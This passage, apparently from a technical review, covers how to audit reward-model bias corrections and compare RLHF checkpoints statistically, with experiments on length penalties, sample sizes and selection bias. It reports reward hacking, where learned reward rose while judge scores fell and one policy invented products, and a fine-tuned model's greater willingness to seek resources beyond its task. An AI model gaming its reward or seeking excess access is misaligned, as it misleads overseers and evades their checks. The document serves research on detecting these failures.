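The proof also depends on the audit responses not coming from the starting model. If the starting model wrote them and β is known, a team can reweight them using the formula for the best policy and estimate both changes without training. This works badly when the trained policy concentrates on responses that the starting model almost never writes. In the brevity experiments on Qwen models, for example, a sample of the starting model's responses would contain very few nine-token answers to reweight.

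Scores based on ranking also don't measure the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves every ranking unchanged, but with a fixed KL penalty it has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty's coefficient, β. Corrections usually change the spread of the rewards, so some of the change in behaviour may come from stronger or weaker optimisation rather than from removing the bias. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction. GRPO's standardisation cancels a uniform change in scale, but a correction rarely changes every group by the same factor.

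### What the trained policies' responses add

A team can always identify the outcome, however, if it has responses from both trained policies and knows how the average true reward and the average of each listed spurious feature differ between them. The proof is short because these differences define the outcomes. The result is useful in practice because it specifies which quantities to measure, and these do not include the audit scores.

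The theorem assumes that rewards and features are bounded on the starting model's responses, so that the averages exist, and that no feature is just a combination of the others. Each feature must also be able to vary while the rest stay fixed. This fails for some natural choices, such as length and number of exclamation marks, because a three-word answer has little room for exclamation marks. Someone must correctly identify the spurious features, and the true reward must be available. The result covers single responses rather than long conversations, and it assumes both policies have reached the best point of the training objective. Real runs stop earlier, but the same comparison still describes the two policies a team actually has.

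A team could apply this by training briefly, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, or by using best-of-N selection, which keeps whichever of the model's N responses the reward model scores highest. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the comparison with a second starting model from a different family.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

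Lamparth and colleagues tested a simple length penalty in training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, for 600 steps of GRPO on a mixed set of user requests. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series scored the responses, and the penalty took away λ points for every 100 tokens:

$$\tilde{R} = R_{\mathrm{RM}} - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

The experiment used three values of λ with four random seeds each, for twelve runs in all. The models then answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and open questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, each model also had to state the probability that its answer was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers.

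| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

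With the stronger penalty, the model answered far fewer open questions correctly while stating slightly higher confidence in its answers. A team that checked only length and MMLU would still have considered the penalty a success. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean the stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

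The comparison with λ = 0 is the best part of the design. The runs without the penalty used the same reward model, prompts and number of steps as the runs with it, but stayed close to the original model on confidence and TriviaQA. The damage therefore came from the penalty and not from ordinary training on this reward model. Few of the case reports in the previous section allow such a firm conclusion.

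The explanation for the damage is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the policy becomes overconfident because the penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly. However, they did not measure whether this reward model favoured stated confidence in the policy's responses. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but lower accuracy accounted for 0.15 of that increase and higher confidence for only 0.04. A shift towards confidence doesn't by itself explain why the model got more answers wrong. They also didn't count refusals, which could lower TriviaQA accuracy, though they consider refusals unlikely to be the cause.

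The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and the results at λ = 4 are too noisy to conclude much from. The experiment used one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Sycophancy, shown in the last row of the table, did not change significantly.

These runs count as substitution rather than overcorrection only because confidence was on the list of spurious features. If nobody had measured confidence, they would have counted as overcorrection, because accuracy fell and no other listed feature changed. The label matters less than the fall in accuracy, which is equally bad either way.

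### Two published corrections, tested again

The GRPO experiment shows a side effect of a length penalty, but it doesn't show a correction that passes a test on fixed data and then fails. To examine that case, Lamparth and colleagues returned to two published methods. One, from Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve to the average reward at each length and subtracts it. The other, from Fein and colleagues' work on reward-model biases, finds a direction in the reward model's internal state that separates long from short responses to the same prompt, and removes it.

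A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected its highest-scoring response with and without the corrections. On AlpacaEval prompts, the curve method reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all the responses pooled together. Among the 64 responses to a single prompt, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

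The pooled correlation between length and reward can improve while the within-prompt correlation gets worse, because some prompts need longer answers. Suppose one prompt has two essay responses of 300 and 400 tokens that both score 2, and another has two factual answers of 50 and 150 tokens that both score 0. Length has no effect on reward within either prompt, but across all four responses the reward rises by about 0.69 per 100 tokens. Subtracting that trend brings the pooled correlation to zero and gives the shorter response a lead of about 0.69 on each prompt. A policy's responses compete only with other responses to the same prompt, so the correction has created a preference for short answers where there was none.

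The next table gives the correlation within prompts for each reward model, and how often a judge preferred the corrected model's choices to the uncorrected model's, after adjusting for length.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, curve method | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, curve method | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
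| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The curve method made the choices significantly worse for two reward models and better for two. Removing the direction improved the choices for four of the five models but did more harm than the curve method on the Allen Institute's model, which already slightly favoured shorter answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the curve method reduced the accuracy of that model's choices from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent.

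Most of these differences are small. Lamparth and colleagues used the curve method at its default strength, although users can adjust the strength for different prompts. Fein and Lamparth also helped develop the method that did better, so an independent comparison would be useful. Nobody measured confidence or sycophancy in the chosen responses, so the failures could be either overcorrection or substitution. The test does show that a pooled correlation near zero is poor evidence that a length correction worked.

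### Thirty works and what they measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and none reported enough to certify a successful mitigation. In five, including the two methods from the re-test, true reward fell in at least one setting. Twelve others measured an improvement in the trained or selected responses but did not report how a stated list of other spurious features had changed. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in true reward on the policy's responses. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence.

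Many of the twelve corrections may have worked without side effects but lacked the measurements to prove it. The standard is demanding, and most of the works predate it. The work of Singhal and colleagues is among the five because balancing the preference data by length sometimes made the results worse. They didn't track another feature, so we don't know whether the balancing removed useful information or moved the policy towards some other fault.

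Correcting several biases together is an obvious improvement over correcting one. Li et al. (2026), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, target length, sycophancy and format, and report better results on a range of benchmarks after training. This is stronger evidence than a test of the reward model alone. Ruling out substitution would still require checking how features outside these three, such as stated confidence, changed in the trained policy's responses.

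### Features that nobody lists

Measuring the true reward is the hardest requirement to meet. A team that could do it easily would train on the true reward instead of a flawed reward model. In practice, teams have to use a proxy, such as TriviaQA accuracy in the GRPO experiment. If the proxy is a model judge, it may share the reward model's errors. A wrong proxy can make the comparison give the wrong result even with perfect measurements of everything else.

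A correction can also change a model's responses without changing their average. If a model states 80 per cent confidence in every answer before a correction, and afterwards 100 per cent in half of them and 60 per cent in the rest, the mean is still 80 per cent. Lamparth and colleagues think this matters little for the biases they study, which mostly shift the average. For a feature like confidence, though, a measure such as the AUROC is useful alongside the mean.

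Dividing features into spurious and relevant is another simplification. Because extra length is partly padding and partly information, the method would usually class length as relevant. A shift towards longer answers would then not count as substitution.

A clean result covers only the features that the team measured, and there is no complete list of features to test. Wang and colleagues searched automatically for biases in the same Skywork reward model that the GRPO experiment used. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the reward model favoured 10 of 17 candidate features that a separate model judge rated unfavourably, including an invented quotation from a named official and triple spaces between words, which few people would have thought to test. The search did not cover stated confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO runs.

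One way to choose which other features to measure is to look for those that correlate with the one being corrected. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses from eight models to people who described a personal conflict and whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore encourage flattery, but it didn't detectably do so in their GRPO runs. Such a correlation is a reason to measure a feature, but it doesn't reliably predict how training will change it.

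### Corrections and composite rewards

Lamparth and colleagues study corrections to a single reward, but a length penalty is also a reward component, with a negative weight. Their GRPO runs therefore trained on two components, the reward model's score and brevity. Neither measures factual accuracy, so a log of both could show no problem while TriviaQA accuracy fell. This is the unmeasured loss described at the start, and it was found only because someone ran a test outside the reward.

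The reasoning behind the proof also applies when a team changes the weight on any component of a weighted sum. Let f be some quality of a response, whether or not the reward includes it. For the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, a small change in the weight $w_i$ changes the average of f at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f]}{\partial w_i} = \frac{1}{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(f,\, r_i \mid x)\right]$$

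The right-hand side is the covariance between the quality and the component among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. In the example where short answers were mostly confident, the covariance between length and confidence under the original reward is about −0.18. Removing the one-point reward for length should therefore raise the share of confident answers by about 18 percentage points. The actual rise is 17.5.

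A team can estimate this covariance from the groups of responses that GRPO already samples, if it also scores some of them for qualities outside the reward. If brevity and factual accuracy have a negative covariance, increasing the weight on brevity will probably reduce accuracy. The estimate has to come from the current policy's responses, because the covariance in a saved set may have the opposite sign. It is only a guide to the effects of small weight changes, since a policy that changes a lot will have different covariances by the end of training. For a large weight change, the team has to train with both sets of weights and compare the two policies' responses.

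## Averages, sampling noise and checkpoint selection

Comparing two policies usually means comparing their average scores, and an average can hold steady while the policy gets much worse on some prompts. Suppose a tenth of an assistant's test prompts are about medicines. After more training the assistant refuses most of these, and its helpfulness on them falls from 0.60 to 0.15. On all other prompts it rises from 0.60 to 0.65. The overall average is then

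$$0.9 \times 0.65 + 0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.60$$

which is exactly where it started. The obvious remedy is to look at smaller groups of prompts, or at single prompts. But small samples are noisy, and a team that looks at enough of them will find apparent collapses in a model that hasn't changed.

### Losses that an average hides

Averaging over several kinds of behaviour can hide a loss in one of them in the same way. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on subtly harmful medical advice and then tested seven kinds of behaviour. Across all seven, the share of acceptable answers fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. On questions about whether the model would seek more resources or access than its task needed, the share fell by about 18 points. The model was fine-tuned on example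 answers, without a composite reward, but averaging can hide a loss in either case.

Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, looked for hidden losses on individual prompts during reinforcement learning. Policies about the size of GPT-2 answered the same 64 prompts at successive checkpoints. A learned reward model scored each answer, and two judges, Claude and an OpenAI model, rated its helpfulness from 1 to 10. This gave 1,920 transitions, each comparing the answers to one prompt at two neighbouring checkpoints. Abahana counted a transition as reward hacking if the learned reward rose and the Claude judge's score fell.

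In 3 of the 12 settings, the checkpoint averages never showed this pattern, but individual prompts did. For one of the three, this result is based on a single transition. The table lists those three settings, the setting with the most reward hacking, and the reference models, which include the starting models.

| Setting | Reward up, judge down | Both up | Both down | Reward down, judge up | At least one unchanged |
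|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 37 | 26 | 27 | 30 | 136 |
| Penalty 0.001 (hidden by averages) | 19 | 20 | 10 | 19 | 188 |
| Penalty 0.03 (hidden by averages) | 12 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 93 |
| Penalty 0.01 (hidden by averages) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 117 |
| Reference models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 512 |
| All settings | 127 | 100 | 99 | 122 | 1,472 |

Some of these cases look real. One policy first answered a question about tax software by naming actual products, but 200 steps later it recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The learned reward went up, while the judges' scores dropped from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

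The counts as a whole, though, look much like chance. If the two scores moved up and down at random, independently of each other, the four combinations in the middle of the table would be about equally common, and they nearly are. Over all settings, the reward fell while the judge's score rose almost as often as the reverse. Chance could also explain why 38 of the 64 prompts had repeated cases of reward hacking, which Abahana takes as a sign that the failures concentrate on particular prompts. Scattering 127 cases at random over 64 prompts would put two or more on about 38 of them.

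Part of the problem is the tolerance, because a score counted as having moved if it changed by more than 0.00000001, so any noise in the judge's scoring was enough. The reference models give a rough idea of how noisy the judge was. Both scores stayed the same on 418 of their 512 transitions, and only one moved on the other 94. Most likely, these models gave identical answers each time and the judge scored about 18 per cent of them differently on a second reading. Raising the tolerance to 0.2 points cuts the 127 cases to 86, but the judges gave mostly whole numbers, so a one-point change caused by noise still counts.

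The study also compares a learned reward with a judge, so it can detect a gamed reward but not a trade between reward components. The same method would work for trades if a team logged harmlessness and helpfulness for each prompt and counted the prompts where one rose and the other fell.

The count of prompts where harmlessness rises and helpfulness falls needs a baseline, which a team can get by sampling the same checkpoint twice. Suppose 9 per cent of prompts show this pattern between two samples from one checkpoint, and 15 per cent between two different checkpoints. Only the extra 6 points need an explanation. Kaplan ran this kind of null test on 40 versions of the models. On the self-interest questions, two samples from the same version typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected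 by chance.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether refusals of harmless prompts have risen from 5 to 8 per cent. It will accept a 5 per cent chance of raising the alarm when nothing has changed, and it wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of this size (the power of the test). With separate random prompts for each checkpoint, the number needed per checkpoint is

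$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.1211}{0.0009} \approx 1{,}055$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two refusal rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve for the chosen error rates. With 500 prompts the team would miss the rise about half the time. A rise half as large, to 6.5 per cent, would take about 3,770 prompts.

Breaking results down by subject therefore takes many prompts. With 100 prompts in a group, a team can reliably detect a rise from 5 per cent only if the rate reaches about 17 per cent. It makes sense to choose a few groups where a loss would matter most and give each of them enough prompts, instead of splitting one general test set in every possible way.

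Reusing the same prompts at every checkpoint makes the comparison more precise, because some prompts are more likely than others to draw a refusal from any version of the model. Suppose 4 per cent of prompts change from answered to refused and 1 per cent change the other way. The net rise is still 3 points, but now only the changed prompts add noise:

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.04 + 0.01 - 0.03^2)}{0.03^2} \approx 430$$

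Reusing the same prompts reduces noise more when the model refuses the same ones consistently. If refusals fell on random prompts each time, reusing the prompts wouldn't help. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case where two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. Pairing the scores by question then halves the variance of the difference (the paper gives a reduction of a third, but its inputs give a half).

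Sampling several answers to each prompt also helps. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7. But more answers can't remove the noise from the choice of test questions.

Reworded versions of the same question are not independent prompts. Miller found that the margin of error on a reading test with many questions about each passage was three times as wide after accounting for the shared passages. A team that makes 1,000 prompts by rewording 100 questions may have little more information than the original 100 would give.

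A better judge may not help much with this kind of noise. Kaplan found that the automatic scorer caused only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability in the comparisons, and the models' own randomness caused most of the rest. A consistently wrong judge is a separate problem that more prompts won't fix. Kaplan also saw the unmodified model's scores vary by up to about 3 points between servers, so it is safer to rerun the old checkpoint alongside the new one than to rely on its saved score.

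These numbers apply only to comparing two particular checkpoints. To show that a reward generally causes a loss, a team has to repeat the training, because two runs with the same settings can produce different results. With the run-to-run variation in Verma's experiments, showing a difference of 5 points takes about 16 runs of each kind, and a difference of 3 points takes about 44. Few teams can afford that many runs of a large model.

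### Testing many axes at once

A team that tracks ten axes runs ten tests at every checkpoint. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 per cent level is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Over 20 checkpoints that makes 200 tests, and about ten false alarms on a model that has stayed the same throughout.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Testing each of the ten axes at 0.5 per cent brings the overall chance of a false alarm at one checkpoint back to about 5 per cent. This makes each test less sensitive, so the team would need about 1,790 separate prompts per checkpoint, instead of 1,055, to keep 80 per cent power for detecting the rise from 5 to 8 per cent.

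When a second test would be less disruptive than stopping the training run, it may be better to respond to an uncorrected alarm by testing that axis again on new prompts. If both checkpoints answer the new prompts and the two tests are independent, the chance of two false alarms in a row is 0.25 per cent for one axis and about 2.5 per cent for ten.

Corrections like these change conclusions. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, reanalysed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claiming one model ranks above another requires both pairing results by question and correcting for the number of comparisons.

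### Floors set in advance

Floors reduce the number of checks a team runs on the data, because the team tests only whether each axis is above the level it chose beforehand, rather than whether anything has changed in either direction.

A checkpoint's measured score should be better than the required limit by more than the sampling noise. Suppose the limit on refusals of harmless prompts is 8 per cent, and a checkpoint refuses 7 per cent of 500 prompts. The upper end of the one-sided 95 per cent interval is about 8.9 per cent, so the team can't be confident that the true rate is under the limit. If the checkpoint refused 7 per cent of 2,000 prompts, the upper end would be about 7.9 per cent, and the checkpoint would pass.

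When a checkpoint has to pass on every axis, this rule needs no correction for the number of axes. A checkpoint that breaks a floor is accepted only if it passes that floor's test by chance, and the probability of that is at most 5 per cent however many other tests there are. More axes do make a good checkpoint more likely to fail at least one test, so a team with many floors needs larger samples to avoid rejecting good checkpoints.

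A team can still override a selection rule it set in advance, but readers are then more likely to learn of the override. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes a selection rule with separate requirements for translation, tool use, and questions about the model's identity and about users in crisis. No checkpoint met all of them. The later checkpoints failed only one identity question, where they went along with a user's false claim that the model had earlier called itself Gemma. The developers waived that question, picked a checkpoint, and listed the failure among the released model's faults.

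The measure used to pick the winner also needs to be fixed beforehand. Verma compared four ways of stabilising the training of one model. One method was ahead on validation accuracy at step 40, and another reached the highest training reward over 100 steps. Someone who picked the measure after seeing the results could call either method the best. Verma recommends naming the measure and the training budget before launch, and preferring a held-out measure to the training reward.

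### When the diagnostics choose the checkpoint

Teams use these diagnostics to choose which checkpoint to release, as well as to detect problems. Choosing the checkpoint with the best score biases that score upwards, because the winner usually came first partly by luck on the test.

Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50 per cent, and each answers a separate set of 36 questions. The standard error is 8.3 points, and the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors too high. The best checkpoint will therefore seem to have an accuracy of about 66 per cent, or about 54 per cent if each set has 500 questions. The bias is smaller, but still present, if all the checkpoints answer the same questions, because they then share some of their sampling error.

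Verma first evaluated the search agent on about 36 questions from each dataset, which gives a margin of error of about 16 points either way. At its best step, the agent scored 66.7 per cent on TriviaQA and 41.7 on Natural Questions. When Verma extended the test to 500 questions per dataset, the scores fell to 55.6 and 35.0 and the ranking of neighbouring checkpoints changed, although the checkpoint that had looked best overall stayed best. Even with 500 questions per dataset, two evaluations differed by nearly eight points, and Verma could not reconcile them. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the two probably differed in something like how they extracted the answers.

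On very small tests, several candidates may tie for first place. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied programs that try many instructions for a language model and keep whichever scores best. In some runs with 16 test items, six to nine candidates tied for the top score, and the program kept the first of them.

A small test set is sometimes enough to choose a good checkpoint. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) selected checkpoints on 64 prompts and checked the choices on 64 others, using many sampled answers to estimate which checkpoint was best. The selection agreed with that estimate in 71 of 72 cases. But the number of answers implies that each choice was among only four policies, and the 72 cases came from just three training seeds, so this is much weaker evidence than 72 independent cases would be.

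It's also unclear how much teams gain by choosing a checkpoint instead of using the last one. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that larger validation sets improved the choice, but it couldn't establish that the chosen checkpoint was better than the last one. It also found that measuring the gain on the same items used to choose the checkpoint can overstate it. A team should therefore report how the chosen checkpoint compares with the last one on new items.

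Sampling noise can also let a checkpoint pass a floor that it actually breaks. Suppose ten checkpoints all fall slightly below a floor, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing anyway. If their errors are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass, and the team will then release a checkpoint that breaks the floor.

Luck is only part of the problem, since a diagnostic score is roughly

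$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{judge's consistent error} + \text{sampling error}$$

and choosing the highest score favours checkpoints for which any of the three is high. If the judge overrates confident answers, selection will favour the checkpoints that sound most confident. The measure has then become a target, even though it was never part of the reward. Picking once from 20 checkpoints applies much less pressure than thousands of training updates. But teams often look at the diagnostics, adjust the reward weights, retrain and look again. After enough rounds of this, the diagnostics are effectively part of the training objective and no longer count as independent measures.

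### Fresh prompts and held-out axes

Testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes the bias from sampling luck. Kaplan did something similar after selecting behaviours rather than checkpoints. Self-interest was one of the two behaviours that had changed most in the first test, so Kaplan wrote new questions for it before running the main experiments. The drop was about 12 points on the new questions, compared with 18 in the first test. The two results are compatible, since the first estimate's interval ran from about 7 to 30 points, but some shrinkage is expected after picking the largest effects.

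*Agaram 2.5B* froze its finalist checkpoint before testing it on any of the sealed prompts, so the answers could not influence the selection. If a team rejects the checkpoint after seeing the sealed results and picks another, those prompts have become part of the selection, and the next candidate needs new ones.

Fresh prompts don't remove the judge's consistent error. *PragReST* (2026), on training models to understand implied meaning, used newly generated questions to choose a checkpoint, removed any that had appeared in training, and gave every checkpoint of a model the same set. But it scored the answers with the same judge and scoring rule that had supplied the training reward. If the policy had learned to exploit that judge, this procedure would tend to pick the checkpoint that exploited it best. The final benchmarks were separate, so they could still have exposed the problem.

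A held-out axis guards against this better, because the team measures it differently and keeps it out of every decision until the end. For an assistant trained on helpfulness and harmlessness, the axis might be factual accuracy on questions with known answers, or the number of missing warnings that human readers find in medical advice. There is less evidence for this remedy than for fresh prompts. The best example is the length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, where a separate test of open questions revealed the damage. That test was outside the reward, but the experiment did not examine the effect of holding an axis back from checkpoint selection.

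A team that holds back an axis such as factual accuracy until the end may also spend weeks training a model that has been getting less accurate from the start. One compromise is to monitor an easy-to-run measure of the axis during training and save a different measure for the final check. For factual accuracy, an automatic quiz could run at every checkpoint, and experts could check a sample of long answers from only the selected checkpoint. If that checkpoint does well on the quiz but the experts find many errors, the quiz has probably stopped being a good measure of accuracy.
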